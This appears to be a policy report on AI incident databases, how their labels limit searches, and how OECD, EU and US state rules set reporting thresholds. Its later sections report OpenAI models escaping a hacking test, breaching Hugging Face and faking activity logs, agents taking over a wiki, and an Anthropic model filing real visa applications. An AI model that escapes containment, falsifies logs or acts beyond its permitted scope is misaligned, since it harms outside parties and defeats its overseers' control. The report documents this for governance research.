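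Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. The OWASP analysis used three, and its reviewer still overrode their consensus in 46 per cent of the reference set. That rate is high enough that a vote among models can't replace human checking, although it doesn't estimate the error rate in the whole corpus, because the reference set had a different mix of categories. Lambros and Wilson published the reviewer's first label, the models' consensus and the final decision for all 1,200 incidents, so other people can examine the disagreements.

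The MIT group also suggests having models score how relevant every category is instead of choosing one. A political deepfake could then score highly under several headings, and a search under any of them would find it. Counting would be harder, because relevance scores don't add up to an estimated total, unlike the probabilities that some medical indexing software produces. To use the scores for counting, researchers would have to compare them with careful human labels on far more than 10 incidents.

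## What the live AI incident databases let users find

Tests of agreement show how often two coders choose the same label, but not whether users can get a database to return the incidents they need. A trade union may want every case in which AI harmed workers, and a health ministry every case in which a chatbot encouraged suicide. Researchers have tried both searches on the live databases.

### A search for harm to workers

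Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the OECD's monitor (AIM) and the AI Incident Database (AIID) for harms to workers, with a focus on the United States. AIM's only usable term was "workers", an option in its "affected stakeholders" filter. Selecting it returned 600 US incidents between January 2023 and 1 August 2024, with 6,744 news reports.

AIM applied the term both to people whose jobs AI had replaced or changed and to engineers under pressure to build AI systems. It marked 35 per cent of the 600 incidents, or about 210, as future threats that hadn't harmed anyone yet, compared with 25 per cent of the whole database. Ledford gives no figure for how many of the 600 really concerned harm at work, so the label's precision is unknown.

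AIID had no filter for workers at all. Ledford therefore downloaded the whole database, then 721 incidents with 3,545 reports, and built a set of labour incidents by hand:

1. Searches for "labor", "jobs" and "worker" turned up incidents whose articles suggested further terms.
2. Seven queries, from "compensation" to "workplace", matched 266 news reports.
3. Those reports belonged to 126 incidents according to the text of the paper, or 127 according to its table.
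4. Ledford kept an incident only if a matching report showed that AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace. This left 57.

The last step required a good deal of judgement. Ledford left out errors in unemployment benefits, leadership changes at AI companies and image searches for "CEO" that returned mostly men, but counted a celebrity's voice or likeness as part of their labour. These choices are defensible, but another researcher could have chosen differently, and the paper reports no second coder. Precision in the table is the share of matching incidents that Ledford judged to be labour-related.

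| Query | Matching incidents | Labour-related | Precision | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 100% | 11% |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 59% | 39% |
| Firing | 19 | 11 | 58% | 19% |
| Unemployment | 8 | 4 | 50% | 7% |
| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 48% | 37% |
| Worker death | 17 | 8 | 47% | 14% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 33% | 19% |
| All seven | 127 | 57 | 45% | 100% |

"Scheduling" returned only relevant results but found just 6 of the 57 incidents. "Compensation" also matched consumer settlements and the internal affairs of AI companies, so two-thirds of its results were irrelevant. Ledford describes "compensation" and "hiring" as the terms with stronger recall, but the table supports this only for "hiring". "Compensation" found no more labour incidents than "firing", and "workplace" had higher precision and recall than either.

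Even the perfect score was partly luck. Ledford writes that "scheduling" matched only incidents about shift-management software, but one of the six was about Amazon's recruiting tool, which matched because an article about it happened to contain the word. Someone looking for biased hiring software would have no reason to search for "scheduling".

The last column measures recall only against the 57 labour incidents that at least one of the seven queries found, so it may overstate true recall. Nobody read the other 594 incidents. If 1 per cent of those involved harm to workers, the seven queries together would have found about 90 per cent of all labour incidents. If 5 per cent did, they would have found about 66 per cent. Reading a random sample of the 594 would have given a rough estimate of the actual share.

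The queries may have missed obscure cases. The matching incidents had an average of 9.3 news reports each, compared with about 4 for the rest of the database. An incident with many articles is more likely to contain the word "workplace" somewhere than one with a single short article, so keyword searches on full text favour incidents that journalists covered heavily.

The labour counts of 600 in AIM and 57 in AIID are not directly comparable. The AIM count includes future threats and is based on automatic labels, while the AIID count excludes speculative harms and is based on one person's reading. The AIM search also covered only one country and 19 months.

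Repeating the AIM search today would probably give a different number even for the same period. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD switched from older machine-learning software to language models for classifying incidents in November 2024, three months after Ledford's search, and has been using them to relabel earlier incidents. A model now labels which stakeholders were affected by an event after processing the top three articles about it.

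AIID had some relevant labels in CSET's harm taxonomy, such as the task the AI performed, but Ledford found them too narrow. One incident concerned an eating-disorder helpline that replaced its human staff with a chatbot. The task label "chatbot" is correct, but users can't learn from it that people lost work that depended on empathy. Ledford devised new labels for the 57 incidents, including "Termination decisions" and "No human override".

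### Chatbots and self-harm in two databases

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, compared the two databases on a narrower question. They wanted to know the number of conversations in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They counted matching incidents for 2024 and 2025.

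A language model read the AIID incidents and found 2 matches in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Both 2024 matches were suicides. Of the 2025 matches, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given dangerous answers, and three were composite stories about a general problem, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association.

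AIM doesn't offer a bulk download, so the team filtered it on the website for US incidents that involved chatbots or content generation and led to death, injury or psychological harm. They downloaded the results in batches of up to 100. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing composite stories and duplicates left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
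| AIM, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

AIM had 9,218 incidents to AIID's 1,460 when the team compared them, and it returned over six times as many matches for 2025. But it contained only half as many individual cases. Much of the difference arose because AIM tends to treat a story that appears more than four days after an event as a new event.

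Counting the people harmed instead of the incidents gives even less stable results. The language model estimated how many instances of harm each AIID record described. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 total comes from two composite stories. One is about a statement from OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other is about chatbot characters designed to promote harm.

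Mengesha and colleagues calculated the estimates in the table's last row without using incident databases. They started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They assumed that the percentage was similar for other chatbots and applied it to all US chatbot users. They estimated that there were 34 million of these users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million conversations of this kind in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

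From OpenAI's published tests, they then inferred that the chatbot responded badly about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. Applying these rates month by month gave an estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

These figures are rough and probably too high. OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it described as challenging, so a model that failed 60 per cent of them may have failed a far smaller share of ordinary ones. But the databases would fall far short even of a much lower estimate. AIID's 12 matches amount to one for every 330,000 estimated harmful conversations in 2025, and AIM's 77 to one for every 52,000. If the estimate were ten times too high, AIID would still have only one match for every 33,000.

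Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury, and no newspaper would have heard of them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well either database covers deaths. But it does show that neither database can measure how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal users, which a regulator would need to know to judge whether the products are getting safer.

### Reporting, exposure and harm rate

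Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw incident count mixes three things: how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much people use the AI system (exposure), and how often harm occurs for a given amount of use (the harm rate). Counts in these databases can therefore differ for reasons other than inconsistent coding. Epidemiologists routinely separate these three factors, because a rise in recorded cases of a disease may only mean that more people took the test.

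Their figures can be combined with AIM's counts to see how much each factor contributed:

recorded matches = exposure × harm rate × matches per harmful conversation

For 2024, this is 4 million conversations × 60 per cent × 3.3 matches per million, or 8 matches. For 2025, it is 12 million × 33 per cent × 19 per million, or 77. The number of conversations tripled, the harm rate fell by almost half, and matches per harmful conversation rose nearly sixfold. If the estimates are roughly right, most of the increase in AIM came from reporting, including repeated reporting of the same cases, and none came from chatbots responding badly more often.

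Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend in chatbot harm as "mitigating", their term for when exposure grows but the harm rate falls, though total harm still rose. A user who saw only AIM's counts might reasonably have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the model gives "mitigating" a probability of only 59 per cent and "escalating" 10 per cent, with the other 32 per cent too uncertain to classify. The finding that the harm rate fell also depends on OpenAI's tests of its own product.

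Exposure and harm rate are the same for two databases that cover the same country and year, so any difference in their counts must come from how they collect, group or label reports. In the self-harm comparison, grouping and composite stories explain most of the difference. When one database's count changes from year to year, any of the three factors can contribute, and coding may not be one of the causes.

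Exposure is often impossible to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and most failed attacks go unreported. For harms like these, nobody can yet tell whether a rising count means more attacks, more successful attacks or more news stories.

### What journalists cover

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions that an event must meet to appear in a public database, from detectable harm to a report that fits the database's definition. The losses compound, so if only half of the remaining events met each condition, 1 in 64 would reach the database.

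Some events are far more likely to enter the databases than others. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car has a good chance because a regulator investigates and the press reports it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Few of its victims would know that software was responsible, and the lender might replace the model before anyone noticed the pattern.

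AIM depends entirely on news outlets, and AIID mostly does. AIID's coverage also depends on who submits reports. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most of them submitted articles they had come across in their ordinary reading rather than searching for incidents. If few of those people read Portuguese or follow farming, the database will contain few incidents from Brazil or from agriculture, however many occur.

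Ledford found that AIM's incidents involving workers were concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation, at a time when the news heavily covered Hollywood strikes over AI. AIM marked 70 per cent of the worker incidents in that sector as future threats. In agriculture, energy and real estate, it recorded many future threats but hardly any that affected workers. It seems unlikely that AI threatens actors' jobs but not farm workers', and a policymaker who relied on these counts could easily misdirect resources.

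News coverage also obscures the causes of incidents. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and found that developers, and the organisations that used their systems, seldom disclosed incidents themselves. It therefore acknowledges that its data under-represent failures in companies' internal processes. This makes recurring failures especially hard to find, because a flawed testing procedure can cause several incidents that look unrelated from outside the company.

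The same bias makes published trends harder to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* reports that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. It also reports that the share of incidents attributed to fraud and scams rose between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of malfunctions can rise even when their share falls. If malfunctions went from 60 of 100 incidents to 90 of 300, their number would rise by half while their share fell from 60 to 30 per cent.

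The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* is more cautious. It sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and presents the results as changes in each theme's share of media coverage. This is the right way to describe data that come only from the news, although readers may still take less coverage of a risk to mean less risk.

### Records without labels

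AIID users can filter only the incidents that someone has labelled. In 2024, when the database held just over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 (at most 29 per cent) with CSET labels and 188 (at most 25 per cent) with labels from the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme. The MIT labels covered more of the database in July 2026, when AIID's page for the scheme showed 988 labelled incidents, about two-thirds of the total.

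When the AI Incident Database launched its first taxonomy, it announced that CSET had applied the taxonomy to every incident admitted by then. The database then grew much faster than volunteers and researchers could label it, and CSET replaced the taxonomy with a second edition, so labelling had to start again.

The AI Incident Database compares its filters to those on a shopping website. A shopper who selects "blue" won't see a blue shirt whose seller left the colour blank, and a user who selects a GMF label won't see any unlabelled incidents, including relevant ones. Missing labels therefore lower recall even when every existing label is correct. If coders have labelled a representative quarter of the database, a search by label can find only about a quarter of the relevant incidents.

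Combining filters makes this worse, because an incident must have labels from both schemes to appear in a search that uses a CSET harm and a GMF failure cause. With the 2024 figures, that search could return at most 188 incidents. If the two groups of coders had picked their incidents independently, about 7 per cent of the database would have had labels from both schemes.

The labelled records aren't typical either. In July 2026, filtering by known GMF goals returned 37 incidents for autonomous driving and only 18 for chatbots, while "Voice Generation" had one incident among the probable goals. Yet generated video, voice and images account for half of all incidents in the database. The most likely explanation is that coders did most of the labelling before these systems became common.

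Uneven labelling can also create a false trend. Suppose a failure occurs 100 times every year, and coders have labelled 90 per cent of the incidents from 2021 but only 10 per cent of those from 2025. A chart of labelled incidents would show the failure falling from 90 cases to 10. Readers would need to know how many incidents from each year were still unlabelled to see that the failure was as common as before.

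Users can't always tell that labels are missing. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page shows counts under the heading "All AIID Incidents". The sector counts add up to 268, but the database held more than 1,400 incidents, so the counts evidently include only those with CSET labels. A reader who took the heading literally would conclude that AI had caused only 7 incidents in finance and insurance and 15 in health and social work.

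GMF covers only technical failures, so an incident with no GMF label may fall outside the scheme or may not have been coded yet. A separate value for "not applicable" would let users tell these cases apart, and showing the number of uncoded incidents next to every search result would warn them that the results may be incomplete.

Automatic coding can fill most of the gaps. MIT's tracker has machine labels for every AIID incident, so its users can find the third of incidents that AIID's filters miss. Some of those labels are wrong, but someone trying to find as many relevant incidents as possible will usually do better with imperfect labels on every record than with careful labels on a quarter of them.

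Observing a live database can show what a search misses, but rarely why. Suppose a union knows that an algorithm unfairly dismissed a warehouse worker, but a search for "firing" doesn't return the case. Perhaps no newspaper covered it, nobody submitted the article, or the article used the word "terminated". A filter could also miss the case because a coder chose a different label or none. The results page looks the same whatever the reason. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would have to take an independent list of known cases, such as court filings, and trace each one through the database. Ledford began with the databases' own records, and so could discover incidents that were hard to find but not ones that were absent.

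### Doubtful entries and missing categories

Databases can also include entries that don't belong. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to three entries in AIAAIC. Two concern smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. They argue that these aren't AI incidents, because no AI application caused the harm. The third is a copyright lawsuit over the training of OpenAI's models, which they think may fall outside the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

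The OECD's definition weakens the objection because it covers harm to which the development of an AI system leads directly or indirectly, and it explicitly includes environmental harm and breaches of intellectual property law. The smog arguably qualifies, and the lawsuit would too if its allegations are true. AIAAIC collects controversies as well as incidents. But Agarwal and Nene are right that a user who combines databases will get inconsistent counts of environmental harm if only some of them include pollution from data centres.

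Agarwal and Nene also compare the fields that AIAAIC and AIID provide, and find them incompatible. AIAAIC has fields for technology, purpose and sector but not for affected parties, while AIID has a field for affected parties but not for the other three. They overlook the schemes that AIID hosts, since CSET's has a field for sector and GMF's has fields for technology and purpose. Their criticism still holds for the many incidents without those labels. They also note that AIAAIC restricts its data on harms to premium members, so most users can't search by harm there.

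Other categories are missing because the schemes are older than the incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, the study of 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, began with two existing harm taxonomies and had to revise them. Both treated violation of privacy as a single harm. The researchers made privacy and security a category and filled it with specific harms from a taxonomy of privacy risks. They also added "Overburdening ecosystems", which they had not found in earlier work. The revised taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories.

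They changed the list of failures more. They started with a taxonomy of engineering failures, but many of the incidents involved problems with how people had used the system, so they added failure modes to cover use. They also split "implementation failures" into hallucination, failure of common sense and failure to comply with contextual norms. Under the older scheme, a made-up legal citation and a tactless reply to a grieving person could have received the same label, and an engineer searching for cases of either to help prevent it would have had to separate them by hand.

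The two databases define an incident as a single event, so *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* warns that harms which build up slowly, such as the devaluation of human creativity, are unlikely to appear in either. The researchers left out AIM because it selects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. When it was unclear whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user had suffered significant harm. Their totals may therefore include harm that never happened, and aren't comparable with those of a database that requires evidence of harm.

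### One scheme or several

The OECD proposes a common reporting form to make incident data compatible. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue that countries should agree on the form before they set up their own reporting systems, because aligning those systems later would be costly and inefficient. Regulators can learn from a failure abroad only if the foreign record contains the facts they need in a searchable format. Without a shared form, somebody has to read the incidents one by one, as Ledford did, for every international comparison.

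The OECD designed the form by collecting 88 criteria from four sources, including AIID and a portal for product recalls, and reducing them to 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 filled gaps. Many of the questions have a fixed list of answers, and submitters can often choose more than one. Someone who reported Amazon's recruiting tool on this form could select "workers" as an affected group and "human resource management" as the business function. A search on those two answers would quickly find the report, along with similar cases from other countries.

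AIID takes the opposite approach and hosts several schemes side by side. A union, an engineer and a privacy regulator have good reasons to group incidents differently, and no committee can anticipate all of them. Someone who needs a new grouping can add a scheme without changing the labels that others rely on. If a common scheme has a bad category, every country that adopts it will overlook the same failures, and nobody will have a second set of labels that could reveal them.

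The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets conditions for new classification schemes to keep the collection orderly. A new scheme must not substantially duplicate an existing one, and its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes. The policy favours schemes whose owners will maintain them and keep labelling new incidents. Ideally, a scheme's categories also map onto those of other major taxonomies.

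The two positions are closer than they seem. Perset and colleagues intend their form to complement national schemes rather than replace them, and they thank Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, who work on AIID, for their contributions. The form mostly standardises which facts a report should contain, while AIID's schemes mostly concern how to interpret those facts. A database could therefore use the form and still let researchers disagree about interpretation.

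The evidence from live searches gives some support both to a common form and to several schemes. Ledford's difficulties support a common form, since a single well-filled field for affected workers would have saved most of the manual work. But AIM already had such a field, and that field still mixed people harmed by AI with people who build it. The study of 499 generative-AI incidents supports having several schemes, because the researchers found neither of the harm taxonomies they started from adequate for a new kind of system. A common form fixed a few years earlier would probably have had the same gaps, and changing it would have required many governments to agree.

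The label counts are the best argument against relying on several schemes. AIID has allowed multiple perspectives since its first taxonomy, but CSET and GMF each covered less than a third of incidents in 2024, and a scheme that covers a quarter of the records isn't much use for counting. AIID prefers but does not require schemes that coders have applied to all relevant incidents. Requiring this would exclude some worthwhile research projects, but clearly marking partial schemes as samples would take very little effort.

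Neither approach would have improved the self-harm comparison much. AIM's 77 matches shrank to three cases because of duplicates and composite stories, which better harm categories would not have removed. A common form also wouldn't lead a newspaper in São Paulo to report a faulty credit score. Reports submitted by people with first-hand knowledge of an incident could help, and the OECD plans to allow them in AIM.

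For searches like Ledford's, a small set of facts recorded for every incident would probably help more than a detailed scheme applied to only some. The OECD's form comes close, with seven mandatory questions: the title, a description, supporting material, the submitter's details, how the AI system was involved, the severity and the type of harm. But the questions on affected groups and business function are optional. If half the submitters skip the question on affected groups, a search for "workers" will miss about half the incidents that harmed workers, even if every country adopts the form.

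## Reporting thresholds and counting rules

Even a well-designed form can only collect facts about events that somebody reports. An editor, a company or a regulator has to decide whether an event counts as an incident, and whether it is one incident or many, before anyone picks a category. These decisions can change a count far more than a wrong label can, and the rules for making them differ across databases and laws.

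### What counts as an incident

The broadest official definition comes from the OECD. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
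- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. Under the notes to the definition, harm to health includes harm to mental health, and harm to property includes a company's financial or reputational losses.

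The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires reporting only for a "serious incident". In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare its definition with the OECD's. The two list similar harms, but most of the EU clauses set a higher threshold. Harm to health must be death or serious harm, and harm to property or the environment must also be serious. Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that ends after three days might not qualify. The EU list omits harm to communities.

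The rights clause is the exception because it covers infringements of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights without using the word "serious". Read literally, it would count an algorithm's unlawful rejection of one job applicant, even though a robot slightly injuring an applicant would not count. Regulators may well read the clause more narrowly.

California's SB 53 has a quite different structure. It applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, and a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

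1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

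A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, lawmakers weakened a clause on hacking so that companies have to report it only when it causes physical harm. A company whose model weights were stolen would therefore not have to report the theft under that clause until someone used them to hurt somebody. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

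An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, and required reports when there was only a potential for serious harm. The final version adopts California's definition.

| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death | Incident | Serious incident | Only if it follows from stolen or altered weights, loss of control or a catastrophe |
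| A near miss | Hazard | No | Only under the deception clause |
| A rights violation | Incident | Serious incident, if it infringes EU fundamental-rights law | No |
| An unauthorised action by a model that injures nobody | Incident if it harms property or rights, otherwise a hazard if harm was plausible | Only if it meets the clause on infrastructure, rights or property | Only under the deception clause, or if the damage is catastrophic |

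Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, and the user does. This is an incident under the OECD's definition. It is probably also a serious incident under the EU's, which covers deaths linked only indirectly to an AI system. In California, it probably counts as neither theft of model weights nor loss of control, so the developer would not have to report it.

Even databases that accept near misses count them differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts them as incidents, while the OECD classifies them as hazards. AIID's Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, would be a hazard under the OECD's definition. Paeth and colleagues planned to align AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", which would make the terms more consistent, but the counts still wouldn't match because AIID would still count near misses as incidents.

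### Which rules apply now

The OECD's definitions are not law. Perset and Aranda call them preliminary and leave each country to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

One of the EU's two reporting duties, Article 73 of the AI Act, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Its deadlines depend on the harm: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest. An amending regulation postponed most of the rules for these systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 will probably produce few reports. A hiring tool like Amazon's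 could discriminate against European applicants for another year without Article 73 requiring its provider to report it.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The Commission planned to issue guidance on serious-incident reporting in 2026.

Article 55, which already applies, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including the most capable chatbots, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no fixed number of days. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amended Act gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will also receive serious incident reports. This may eventually put many reports in one place.

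California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must also produce an annual report (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York passed the RAISE Act in 2026 and set up an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the act.

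SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, lets California designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, even if that standard doesn't require reports to the state. If developers began reporting to the federal government instead, California's count could fall to zero even if models failed as often as before.

### Two cases below the line

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI said the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

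At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, so the deception clause arguably applied. If it did, the reporting requirement would depend on whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and careful officials could easily disagree about that.

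Deciding whether an event crosses a threshold is a coding task like any other, except that a wrong decision leaves no record for a second coder to check.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for strengthening SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow rule, saying SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

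OpenAI has also reported an event that it may not have had to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report with the European Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds no clause in the EU definition that the wiki episode obviously meets. A code of practice that OpenAI signed states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it safer to report when in doubt. But if some companies report doubtful events and others don't, differences in their totals will partly reflect how cautious each company is.

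In the second case, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when that failed to load, it used the real one. None of the applications were processed. Curi, Caputo and Fried report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that Anthropic discovered these and other incidents in late September, contacted the State Department on 8 October and published its own account the next day.

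SB 53's injury clauses don't apply because no one was hurt. The applications look like a hazard at most under the OECD's definitions, and they don't obviously fit any clause of the EU definition.

The federal response came quickly:

- On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain how it would enforce the demand or penalise companies that failed to comply.
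- The following week the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.
- On 16 October three agencies issued ten voluntary practices, including one on notifying the government. These are the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent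 risk of a control incident, and they offer channels for reporting both.

Under this definition, the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both look like incidents. But the definition would exclude a biased hiring tool that worked as its operator intended. It also excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, so a company has to work out why a model misbehaved before it can tell whether the event counts. A company with poor logs may get this wrong.

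The voluntary practices leave open how incident information will be shared. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed this among the areas for future work.

### What lies below the threshold

The definitions and the two cases show where the reporting thresholds are, but not how many events fall below them, because the rules don't require anyone to report those events. In July, KQED found only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that the other developers' silence did not prove that they had had none. By September, Meta had also disclosed one.

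Regulators are not much better informed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a November report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU. The Commission wouldn't need to ask if it already had reliable reports.

California's annual report may have the same weakness. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A total of zero could mean that there were no serious incidents, that there were some but they injured no one, or that companies broke the law by not reporting them.

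The state laws also leave out systems that aren't frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that RAISE defines a frontier model by the resources used to train it, which are a poor guide to what an agent built on a smaller model can do. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also argue that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

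### Narrow and wide thresholds

The best practical argument for a narrow threshold is that somebody has to read the reports. Suppose a regulator has five analysts who together work 8,000 hours a year. If a wider rule raises the number of reports from 200 to 20,000, the time available for each falls from 40 hours to 24 minutes, and the analysts may well miss a serious case that they would have caught among 200. Companies have the same problem internally. Sidhu and colleagues describe how automated monitoring produces many alerts that people then have to check.

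A rule that counts only actual harm is clearer than one that also counts near misses. A company can usually establish whether someone died, although it may be harder to tell whether its model was responsible. Whether something could have caused harm depends on what harms the person deciding can imagine, so two companies could report very different numbers of near misses from the same behaviour.

A narrow counting rule produces counts that are easier to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares the growth of AI use with the growth of incidents, combines actual harms, thwarted attempts at misuse and lawsuits in a single index. It acknowledges that the index is a very noisy signal of how often frontier AI goes wrong. An increase could come from more injuries, more bans of abusive users or more lawsuits.

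The case for a wide threshold is that near misses can reveal a failure mode before it harms anyone. Suppose models escape from tests 20 times a year and one escape in 100 injures somebody. If only injuries had to be reported, the regulator would wait five years on average for its first report, after about 100 escapes. A rule that included near misses would produce a report after the first escape. GovAI therefore recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

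This argument is strongest for rare failures, such as loss of control, where waiting for harm could be disastrous. It is weaker for biased hiring or bad medical advice, where there are probably enough actual victims to learn from. A regulator could sensibly require near-miss reports only for the first kind.

Near-miss counts are a poor way to compare companies. If two developers each have 50 escapes, and one detects 40 while the other detects 5, the more careful developer will appear eight times worse. Hoefer adds that a candid report may be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer, since it records what failed and when the company knew. Companies that expect a lawsuit therefore have good reason to write less.

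A two-tier reporting system would avoid some of these problems. Companies would have to report serious harms in full, and could report lesser events briefly, with some protection from penalties. McGregor and colleagues proposed something similar for AIID's incidents and issues, partly by analogy with aviation. They argued that if countries penalise companies for failing to disclose incidents, a tier for events not presumed to be incidents would let companies disclose an event before settling how to classify it. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours to protect developers that report early and candidly.

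The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly addresses near misses. Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions them, while the code refers to them three times, as grounds for reviewing a company's safety framework, updating its report on a model and identifying risks. Companies that signed the code therefore have to take near misses into account, but they commit to reporting only serious incidents. A regulator looking for a failure that recurs across several companies won't see the information each one holds about its near misses.

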